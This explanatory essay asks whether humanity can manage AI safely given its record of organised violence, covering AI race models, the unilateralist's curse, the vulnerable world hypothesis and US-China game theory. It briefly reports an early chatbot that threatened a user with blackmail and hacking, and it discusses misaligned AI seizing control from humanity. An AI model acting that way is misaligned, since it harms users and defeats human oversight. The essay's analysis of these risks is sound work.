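# Can humanity safely manage AI, given its record of collective harm?

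## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which used to need a human mind, such as writing, programming, planning and research. Companies build the leading systems by training large mathematical models on text, images and computer code, then training them further to follow instructions and rules of conduct. Those companies, their customers and the governments that oversee them decide what the systems do. Whether humanity can manage AI safely therefore depends on people as well as machines, and organised groups of people have a record of using many powerful technologies to cause harm.

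Managing AI involves three tasks that are easy to confuse. Engineers must make a system act on the intentions or values they want it to have, which researchers call alignment. People must decide which values those should be, and they have never agreed on this. Institutions, meaning lasting sets of rules and the bodies that apply them, must keep whoever controls the system from using it to hurt others.

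Engineers have not yet solved the problem of making AI do what people intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence, describes how an early version of a leading chatbot threatened a user with blackmail and hacking, though nobody had intended it to. The report leaves open whether current lines of research will be enough as systems grow more capable. But suppose that engineers succeed completely, and that a government planning to invade its neighbour has a perfectly obedient AI. Its officers ask the AI for a supply plan, for weaknesses in the software that runs the neighbour's power grid, and for broadcasts that will persuade the population to surrender. The AI does all of this without malfunctioning. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) calls a system aligned, in a narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or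 users want, and the invader's AI meets that definition.

Alignment may even increase the risk of misuse. An army can't plan a campaign with a system that ignores orders, so large-scale deliberate misuse seems to require an AI that is at least partly aligned. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung develop this argument for hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in virtually every intellectual task. A misaligned system of this kind might seize control from humanity, and so might the few people who command an aligned one. They don't call this dilemma inescapable, because they think some alignment methods need not increase the risk of misuse, though many current ones plausibly do.

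The reply that a properly aligned AI would refuse to help the invader uses "aligned" in a wider sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts a system as misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. The invader's AI is aligned with its users but badly misaligned with society, so whether an AI would refuse depends on who chose its values. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment research could serve censors, points out that the techniques that stop a chatbot from spreading hate speech would also let a malicious owner turn it into a tool of censorship and manipulation. Even if almost everyone agreed on a good set of values, a government that rejected them could train its system on others.

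### The record of collective harm

Collective harm here means harm that organised groups do with the tools of their time. European slave traders forced more than twelve million Africans onto ships bound for the Americas, using the best navigation, bookkeeping and marine insurance of the age. The German army released chlorine gas at Ypres in 1915 with the help of one of the world's most advanced chemical industries. A generation later, the Nazi state used a modern railway network to carry Jews from across Europe to their deaths.

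Such acts differ from ordinary crime, which a working state punishes, and from accidents such as the reactor explosion at Chernobyl, which nobody wanted. Most people who take part in collective harm are following orders, contracts or the law, so some familiar ways of measuring failure are too narrow. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) defines a governance failure as a bad outcome that results from a breach of existing controls. That definition excludes the harm done by a slave trader who sailed from Liverpool in 1780 with his papers in order, because British law permitted the slave trade until 1807. The record therefore raises doubts about the people who write the rules as well as those who break them. Some cases are mixed. If a company's staff discover that its product is poisonous and its managers knowingly go on selling it, what began as an accident becomes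 collective harm.

The same history also contains restraint, meaning deliberate decisions not to develop, spread or use a technology that someone has reason to want. Nuclear weapons provide examples of all three. In the early 1960s President John F. Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Vermeer notes that dozens of countries have had the means to build or acquire the bomb, but only ten have done so, and one of those, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal. In 1974 supplier countries formed a group to limit the spread of nuclear weapons by restricting transfers of nuclear material. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. How much treaties contributed to any of this is disputed.

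Nuclear technology also illustrates several terms that recur in arguments about AI. It is *dual-use*, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful or military uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. An AI that finds flaws in software is also dual-use, because the software's owner can use it to repair the flaws and a thief can use it to exploit them. *Verification* means checking that parties to an agreement are keeping their promises, as when inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure the uranium at an enrichment plant. The agency, founded in 1957, is an institution, as are the treaties it helps to apply. A *norm* is a shared expectation about acceptable conduct that people maintain through approval and blame. A very strong norm is called a taboo, such as the one against dropping a nuclear bomb on a city, which would bring revulsion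 on any government that broke it.

Restraint is hard to sustain when it disadvantages the party that practises it. In a *collective action problem*, each party does best by acting alone, though all would be better off if they acted together. The United States and China may be in this position over AI. Analysts quoted in ABC News's *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) said that an AI catastrophe would devastate both countries, but that military and economic rivalry made substantial cooperation unlikely soon. In September 2026 President Donald Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins." At their summit later that month, President Xi Jinping spoke of keeping AI under human control. The two countries face a collective action problem only if both governments take the danger seriously. The analysts disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is, and a government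 that thinks it remote may see nothing to gain from cooperating.

When parties do hold back, one of them may be tempted into *free riding*, which is benefiting from the others' restraint without holding back itself. A company that trained its next model at full speed while its rivals paused for safety work could use their findings and take their customers.

### What would count as safe

Some people consider AI safely managed if it causes no catastrophe, meaning an event that kills millions of people or permanently deprives humanity of control over its future. Others ask that harms stay within bounds, which is how countries treat road traffic. Traffic kills more than a million people a year worldwide, and governments require licences, crash tests and insurance rather than banning cars. A more demanding standard also requires that people share fairly in the benefits, so that AI does not enrich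 and empower a few owners at everyone else's expense.

A policy can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Suppose a single state kept all advanced AI in a few guarded buildings. It might well prevent terrorists from using the technology, but it might share none of the benefits. If it went on to subjugate other countries, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung would count that as a catastrophe in its own right. Free distribution, by contrast, spreads useful tools widely but also gives them to fraudsters. The management of nuclear weapons has so far met the no-catastrophe standard, if that means no nuclear war since 1945. Vermeer nonetheless calls the record of non-proliferation mixed, because the risk of nuclear conflict remains and the established powers keep modernising their stockpiles and threatening to use them.

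Avoiding catastrophe is also the hardest standard to test by experience. ABC News reported that a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies, saw a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade. If that estimate were right, ten years without disaster would be likely even if nobody managed the danger any better, and so would be weak evidence of good management. Fraud and hacking, by contrast, happen often enough for a government to count them and see whether its measures work.

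### AI in December 2026

Frontier AI is the field's term for the most capable general systems at a given time. These systems now work as agents. A person sets a goal, and the agent works through many steps, writing and running programs, looking things up and correcting its own mistakes, without someone directing each step.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures this ability by the length of the tasks that a model can finish. Its measure, the 50% time horizon, was introduced by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) and is the time that humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. At the start of 2026 it was about five hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and a model released soon afterwards reached about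 twelve, though the margin of error on that figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially, and put the doubling time in METR's original chart at four months.

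A doubling every four months is an eightfold increase each year. If the trend continued, the horizon would become 64 times as long over the two years diplomats might take to negotiate a treaty on AI.

An AI with a twelve-hour time horizon can't necessarily replace an employee for a day and a half. METR's explanation, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, compares its tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do without knowing the project, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. Models are also weaker where success is a matter of judgment. When METR had them design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of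 an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further, arguing that charts of task length badly mislead. Naam compared estimates of METR-style horizons with figures OpenAI and Google had recorded in their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because they depend on a conversion from a different index of AI ability, but it would be hard to attribute such a large gap to the conversion alone.

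These weaknesses are less reassuring about misuse than about jobs. A person who wants to do harm with an AI can make the judgments himself and give the system the parts of the work whose results can be checked. Breaking into a computer is one such task, because the intruder knows at once whether it has worked.

Three American companies build the strongest models available to the public. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were level on Epoch's capabilities index in November, and that Astra was three points behind on Artificial Analysis's index. Google is close, as its Gemini 4 Argon tied with Fable 5.2's predecessor in October, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Because the margins are so small, a company that stopped work on its own would delay progress at the frontier very little.

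The makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, trail these companies. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached each leading open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills. Raschka could compare only public models, so the lag behind the companies' unreleased models may be greater. If the lag between public models stays about the same, then well under a year after a company restricts its best public model, people with enough computing power will be able to run a comparable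 one on their own machines, where the company cannot cut them off.

### Four answers

People who have considered whether institutions can restrain the harmful use of AI tend to give one of four answers. Some believe competition will prevent restraint, because any company or state that slows down falls behind one that doesn't. Others think the main danger is people who already hold power, since obedient AI could let a few officials or executives dominate everyone else. A more hopeful view is that humanity can hold back, as it has from some weapons and lines of research, when enough people recognise the danger and build institutions to contain it. And some think society can adapt instead, by strengthening its defences and adjusting its laws as AI spreads, much as it did with earlier technologies that nobody managed to stop.

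## The view that competition defeats restraint

On this view, competition will lead people to hurry the development of a dangerous technology even if none of them is wicked and all of them would prefer it to develop slowly. If that is right, replacing the people who run AI companies and governments with better people would change little, because the newcomers would face the same choices.

### The commons and the logic of groups

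The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the argument its best-known form in "The Tragedy of the Commons", a 1968 essay in the journal *Science*. Hardin imagined a pasture open to every herder in a village. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the proceeds from it, while the whole village shares the damage from overgrazing. Suppose there are ten herders, and each added cow is worth 1 to its owner but does 2 worth of damage to the grass. The owner gains 1 and bears a tenth of the damage, or 0.2, for a net gain of 0.8, while the village as a whole loses 1. Every herder has the same incentive, so they keep adding cows until the pasture fails. Hardin thought appeals to conscience were useless, because people who ignore them gain an advantage over those who heed them. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", meaning laws and taxes that most of the people affected accept. The political scientist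 Elinor Ostrom later found that many communities had maintained their commons under rules they made themselves, so ruin is a risk but not inevitable.

Three years before Hardin, the economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people with a common interest often fail to act on it. If a campaign wins cleaner air, everyone breathes it, including those who didn't help, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. Olson expected large groups to fail unless they could compel their members to contribute or offer rewards that only contributors receive. Small groups do better, because one member may gain enough from the shared benefit to provide it alone.

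Under Olson's theory, having only a few frontier AI developers does not ensure restraint, because no single company can slow AI progress alone in the way that one shipping line can pay for a lighthouse. Olson saw the same difficulty in markets, where nearly all firms must join an agreement to limit output and keep prices up, since a firm that stays out profits from the others' restraint and undoes it. A pause in AI development is vulnerable in the same way. The theory also suggests that a handful of AI companies would win a political fight over AI rules, because they have billions at stake and can organise far more easily than a public of hundreds of millions, each of whom bears a small share of the risk.

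Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) described the American companies as stuck in this dilemma, since any company that slows down alone risks defeat. The companies at least have a government above them that can bind them all at once by law. Such a law is an example of Hardin's mutual coercion, and no company would lose its place in the domestic race by obeying it.

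### The security dilemma

No authority above governments can impose such a law. A government that feels threatened must provide its own defence, and its preparations may frighten a neighbour that had no hostile plans. The neighbour arms in turn, and both end up poorer and less safe. The political scientist John Herz called this the security dilemma in 1950. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that China and the United States are in this dilemma and must escape it before they can have a real dialogue on military AI.

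In "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether outsiders can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. A country that fortifies its border alarms nobody, but a country that builds tanks might be planning to repel an invasion or to launch one. Jervis thought the danger was greatest when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell a defensive build-up from an offensive one.

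AI clearly meets the second of these conditions. A data centre that trains a model to design drugs looks the same from outside as one that trains a model to break into power grids, and the same model may do both. It is less clear whether AI favours attackers, since defenders can use it too.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider the claim that powerful AI would let the United States shift the balance of power dramatically in its favour. They allow that this may be technically impossible, but argue that rival states that believe it, and find it threatening enough, become more likely to take extreme preventive action. Patell and Guest therefore suggest that the United States could make itself safer by demonstrating that it would not use powerful AI to threaten others. Under Jervis's conditions, this would be hard because foreign observers can't tell from a data centre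 whether a country's intentions are peaceful, and those intentions may change under the next president.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, turned the argument into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as planned with probability s, where s is the winning team's level of precautions, and otherwise causes a disaster.

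Suppose each team's score is its capability minus its level of precaution, s, and the team with the highest score wins. A team with capability 0.9 that takes full precautions (s = 1) scores −0.1. A weaker team with capability 0.6 that settles for s = 0.4 scores 0.2, so it wins, and everybody faces a 60% chance of disaster (1 − s).

None of the teams wants this. Each values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

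Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. In the first case, no team knows how capable it or any other team is. A team that reduces its precautions by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But with n teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the reduction only adds ε to the chance of disaster. The equilibrium is where the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(e × n), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

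"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build AI first, each of which can get ahead by skimping on safety. When ability and skimping affect the race equally, and each team thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If that enmity is halved, five teams still run a 60% risk, but two teams take full precautions and the risk disappears. The risk also falls when ability matters more to who wins, because a team then gains less ground by cutting corners.

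More information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, a result that Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. Two bitter rivals (e = 1, µ = 2) both take full precautions when neither knows anything about capabilities. If each learns only its own, a team with low capability takes more risk, and the paper's formulas put the chance of disaster at 33%. If each also learns the other's, the chance rises to 42%, because the leader then sets its precautions by the size of its lead and takes few when its rival is close behind.

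As an exception, extra teams increase safety when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams gamble in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to come first among many.

Frontier AI development today is closest to the case in which everyone knows everything, because independent testers publish scores for the leading AI systems. Under the assumptions of the model of competition, a lead as narrow as the current one leaves almost no room for precautions.

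Those assumptions are restrictive. The model has one race and one winner, whereas real companies release one product after another and can recover from a late start. It also assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, though customers also pay for reliability and some safety work improves the product. Nobody can measure µ or e for the actual AI industry, so the percentages show the direction of each factor's effect, but not the size of the danger. The model also leaves out regulators and binding agreements, which the paper recommends for escaping the equilibrium.

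An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the closer the contest between two powers, the more sense it makes for them to declare a truce, because both would then obtain transformative AI at about the same time and neither would dominate. This is compatible with the view that a narrow lead makes an unregulated race more dangerous, because that danger makes an agreement more valuable to both sides.

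### The unilateralist's curse

The teams in the race model want to win. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that restraint can fail even among people who care only about the common good.

Suppose that several developers could each publish the trained parameters of a dangerous model, and that publication could not be undone. Publishing would do more harm than good, but each developer must judge this for itself, and does so in good faith. One misjudgment is enough to release the model, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic developer, even though the average judgment may be excellent. If each developer independently has a probability p of misjudging, the chance that all n of them get it right is (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 5%, that chance is about 40% with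 ten developers and 64% with twenty.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have brought rabbits in but hadn't. Austin reportedly thought a few could do little harm and would provide some hunting, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. The four governments thought to know the mechanism had each chosen to keep it secret. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to call the decision to publish wrong.

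The same arithmetic applies to blocking an agreement. If ten governments must all ratify a treaty, and each has a 5% chance of mistakenly rejecting a good one, the treaty has about a 40% chance of failing.

These figures depend on the actors judging independently. Developers who read the same research and hire from the same universities will tend to make the same mistakes, and if they all erred together the chance would fall back towards 5%. Actors can also allow for the curse. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse doesn't afflict every group of agents, because those who know they are fallible act more cautiously. In an earlier example from Bostrom and colleagues, a lone actor should go ahead if its estimate of the benefit is above zero, but where four actors could each go ahead, each should wait for an estimate one standard deviation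 above zero.

A rule is easier to follow than such a calculation, which requires an actor to know roughly how many others are in its position and to distrust its own judgment when it feels most certain. In their working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas observe that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards action. They recommend deferring to existing laws and customs wherever this would lift the curse if everyone did it. For AI, this helps only as far as suitable laws exist, and it gives no protection against a developer who doesn't care about the common good.

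### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) extends this pessimism from particular decisions to technology in general. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Nuclear weapons have not destroyed civilisation, partly because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Almost everybody would have refrained, but any large population includes a few people who are vengeful, deluded or merely curious enough to destroy a city, and a few hundred of them would have been enough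 to wreck civilisation.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

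Cheap weapons are one route to that outcome. Another is a technology that gives powerful states a reason to use it destructively. Nuclear weapons would have done this if a state could have struck first without facing retaliation. Bostrom's third route resembles Hardin's pasture, in that many actors each do slight damage that adds up to ruin. He also includes bad luck, in which a well-coordinated world tries something that proves fatal.

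One of Bostrom's examples closely resembles an AI race. Before the first nuclear test, scientists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it would not. Bostrom imagines that their calculations had instead left a 1% chance of ending life on Earth, and that they needed ten more years to rule it out. He thinks the project's leaders might have gone ahead because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first and would not stop for a 1% risk.

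Bostrom proposes a drastic remedy because he finds the milder ones inadequate. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Delaying the most dangerous inventions and hastening protective ones buys time. Changing people's motives does little against cheap weapons of mass destruction, because one determined person may be enough. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of such people might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. That leaves preventive policing thorough enough to catch anyone who starts preparing an attack, and global governance strong enough to hold states to agreements they badly want to break. To illustrate the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, and software sending suspicious footage to officers. At $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output.

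Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question and deliberately says almost nothing about the drawbacks of the remedy. The most obvious drawback is that the people who ran such a system would have more power over others than any government in history, and the way governments have behaved is much of the reason to doubt that humanity can manage AI. The hypothesis is also hard to test. If no invention has destroyed civilization so far, that might be luck, or it might be that no such invention is possible.

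### When restraint is rational

These arguments suggest that restraint will fail, but they don't show that it must. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help find the point at which restraint would succeed. Suppose that two countries each decide whether to restrain frontier AI or to race. If both restrain, each gets 5. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 3, because both spend resources on the contest and neither gains a lead. If one or both race, there is also a probability p of a disaster, which would leave each country with −20 instead of these amounts. The table gives the average result for each country, with country A's first.

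| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 5, 5 | −20p, 10 − 30p |
| A races | 10 − 30p, −20p | 3 − 23p, 3 − 23p |

Suppose p is 10%. If B restrains, A gets 5 by restraining and 7 by racing. If B races, A gets −2 by restraining and 0.7 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and each gets 0.7 instead of the 5 each would get if both restrained. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which defecting is each side's best move whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both cooperated.

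Now let p be 30%. If B restrains, A gets 5 by restraining and only 1 by racing, so it does better to restrain too. But if B races, A gets −6 by restraining and −3.9 by racing. B has already created the danger, so A loses less by racing too. This is an *assurance game*, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the other will, and to defect if it is not. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone.

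The change comes at p = 1/6, or about 17%, where 10 − 30p equals 5. That threshold depends on invented payoffs. If a disaster left each side at −40, the threshold would fall to 10%, the same chance that the Anthropic researcher quoted by ABC News gave for AI killing everyone within a decade. People who agree on the odds of disaster may therefore be playing different games if they disagree about how bad it would be.

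The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to restrain doesn't make restraint the better choice unless there is a penalty for breaking it. With p at 10%, an enforceable penalty of 3 for racing would make restraint better whatever the other side did. In the assurance game, confidence that the other side will restrain can be enough. With p at 20%, a country does better to restrain if it thinks the other is at least 71% likely to do the same. With p at 30%, that threshold falls to 34%.

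Writers disagree about which game best models the contest between the United States and China. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma that the two countries play once. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant result in the model is that each country sabotages the other. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, in Fortune (2026), think the contest is more like a stag hunt, partly because both countries gain from preventing mistakes, such as a crisis that begins when one overestimates the threat from the other.

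Both games may apply to the same technology at different stages. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, another LessWrong post, describes building nuclear weapons as possibly a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that arms alone can take what it likes from the other. Using the weapons is a stag hunt under a few assumptions, because each side would rather hold its fire as long as the other does.

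### The United States and China

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. If this means that each state should prefer joint restraint to a joint race, the table supports it at every value of p, since 5 is always more than 3 − 23p. If it means that each state should hold back voluntarily, the table supports it only when p is above 1/6, and only for a state that trusts the other to hold back too.

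Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, also states explicitly that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Such confidence is scarce. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported in September that each country saw the other as the problem. Wagman proposes a pact that would not depend on trust, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Martin and Kelly's second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, likewise argues that outsiders could verify and independently audit limits on frontier development. Their case for restraint depends heavily on this claim, because without verification neither government could know whether the other was holding back.

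A common reply is that the two sides don't agree about p, so one confident government can start a race that a more worried one then joins. Suppose that one government puts p at 5% and the other at 30%. The first expects 8.5 from racing alone and 5 from joint restraint, so it will race if it can. The second would prefer joint restraint, but it can see that the first will race, so it races too, although it expects −3.9 from the result.

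But the confident government also expects to do worse if both sides race, which it values at 1.85, than if both hold back, which it values at 5. So it should be willing to sign an agreement that neither side would gain by breaking. Inspection and penalties could therefore still secure restraint when the governments disagree about p, though goodwill alone could not.

Agreement is impossible if one side prefers racing to any pact, a situation game theorists call deadlock. In a comment under *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, its author notes that this can happen when the chance of disaster is very low and the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing. One change to the table can produce deadlock. If a joint race is worth 6 to each side before accounting for disaster, perhaps because competition speeds up medicine and industry, then a government that puts p below about 4% prefers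 the race to joint restraint. Inspections couldn't change that preference, because it doesn't depend on fear that the other side will cheat.

The table also treats the two countries as equals. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. Suppose that joint restraint is worth only 2 to the country that is behind. That country then has reason to race unless p is above 27%, compared with 17% for its rival. A threat to restrict trade works like the penalty in the prisoner's dilemma, by lowering the payoff from racing. Better terms for the country that is behind would also work, by raising its payoff from restraint.

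The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argued in July 2026 that China wants arms control on AI because it is behind, and that it intends to cheat. Because the rule of law would hold the United States to its commitments, the institute argued, an agreement would restrain only the United States. It cites Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's under nuclear agreements. These precedents show that states have cheated on treaties, which is a good reason to insist on inspection, but they are weak evidence of what the Chinese government now plans.

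In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison (2023) were similarly sceptical of proposals to pause or abolish AI. They wrote that no great power had ever given up a new technology while fearing that a competitor might use it to threaten its survival. Their account of the Cold War is more hopeful. The United States and the Soviet Union kept competing, but they also banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, limited missile defences and worked to keep the bomb from spreading to other states.

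Kissinger and Allison argue that this was possible because each side came to see that it could not win a nuclear war. By 1962, American intelligence estimated that even after a successful first strike on the Soviet Union, retaliation might kill 62 million Americans. An estimate like that leaves little room for argument about whether disaster is likely enough to matter. Governments have no comparable estimate for AI. Each side could count warheads, but a judgment about p depends on disputed forecasts of what future systems will do.

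## The view that people with power are the danger

Competition can produce a bad result even when everyone involved means well. Many people doubt that everyone does. They expect rulers, armies and companies to turn AI against others because such groups have done so with earlier technologies. Their argument has a simple form:

1. Organised groups have repeatedly used superior technology to conquer, enslave and kill.
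2. AI is a superior technology.
3. So organised groups will use AI to conquer, enslave and kill.

### The argument from history

The first premise is easy to support. On 2 September 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns, artillery and gunboats fought about 50,000 Sudanese outside Omdurman. The army killed more than 10,000 of them in a morning and lost 48 men. In the Congo, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled as a private possession from 1885 to 1908, soldiers with modern rifles held women hostage until their husbands brought in enough wild rubber. Estimates of the death toll range from about one million to more than ten million, mostly from hunger and disease. Historians can't narrow the estimates much because nobody had counted the population beforehand.

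States killed on a larger scale in the twentieth century. Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews and millions of others. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, put total deaths in the Second World War at about 73 million. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2015) calculated that the two world wars and the regimes of Stalin and Mao together killed about 50 people per 100,000 each year, averaged over the century. That is comparable to the highest national murder rates today.

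Organised groups can kill on a huge scale without superior weapons. In 1994 killers in Rwanda murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days, many of them with machetes. The Soviet secret police shot roughly 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938 with ordinary firearms, working to regional quotas. Officials drew up lists of names and passed orders down, and in Rwanda radio broadcasters told listeners whom to hunt. This makes the comparison with AI more worrying, because AI is good at reading messages, compiling lists and coordinating large numbers of people.

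How much the argument proves depends on what its conclusion means. The historical record supports the prediction that some group will do serious harm with AI about as well as history can support any forecast. But it falls well short of showing that the harm will be so great that nobody could call AI safely managed. A list of atrocities leaves out the times when someone had the means to commit one and didn't. France could easily overrun Luxembourg, for example, but few people expect it to. The past is also a poorer guide if people or their institutions have become less violent, which scholars have debated for fifteen years.

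### Has organised violence declined?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that nearly every kind of violence has declined, some over centuries and some only since 1945. He mostly plots rates of violence over time and looks for historical changes that might explain them. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Long Peace* lists some of his figures. Surviving societies without a state lost an average of 524 people per 100,000 to war each year. Twentieth-century Germany, with two world wars, lost 144, and the world early in this century lost 0.3.

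Comparing rates in this way may make large societies look less violent than they are. The researchers Falk and Hildebolt object that such ratios ignore how population size affects war deaths, according to the Scientific American article *Steven Pinker*. A village of 200 that loses ten people in a raid has lost 5% of its population, a larger share than most modern states have ever lost in a war. By their analysis, people in non-state groups are on average no more or less violent than people in organised societies.

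Cirillo and Taleb dispute the idea of a decline on different grounds. They collected 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 deaths, and studied the largest. A few enormous wars account for most of the deaths, so the average over a quiet period is a poor measure of the danger. Using the world's population as an upper limit on the deaths in any one war, they estimate that the true average toll of large conflicts is roughly two to three times the average in the historical record. Wars that killed at least five million people came about 93 years apart on average, though the gaps varied greatly. If such wars occur at random at that rate, about half the gaps between them will last at least sixty years. Cirillo and Taleb present their results as contradicting the idea of a long peace, but their evidence better fits their more cautious statement that the data are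 neither for nor against a structural change in violence.

In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker had already replied to an earlier article by Taleb. He explains that the Long Peace describes the years since 1945, when wars between great powers and between developed states almost disappeared, and that he never offered it as a forecast. Besides the count of wars, he cites declines in conscription and in military spending as a share of the economy, and the fact that developed states had stopped planning wars against each other. Pinker accepts that war may have become less likely while the worst possible war has become more destructive.

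The political scientist Bear Braumoeller tested whether war has declined using the Correlates of War, a standard data set covering the past two centuries. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he found no long-term fall in how often wars start or how deadly they become, apart from a drop in new conflicts at the end of the Cold War. He calculated that if humans keep fighting 50 wars a century, there is about a 13% chance that one in the next hundred years will kill more than 1% of the world's population in battle. A review published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, finds his case on the frequency of conflict fairly convincing but says that much of his criticism is aimed at a straw man. Pinker himself describes a decline that is jagged, reversible and mostly post-1945.

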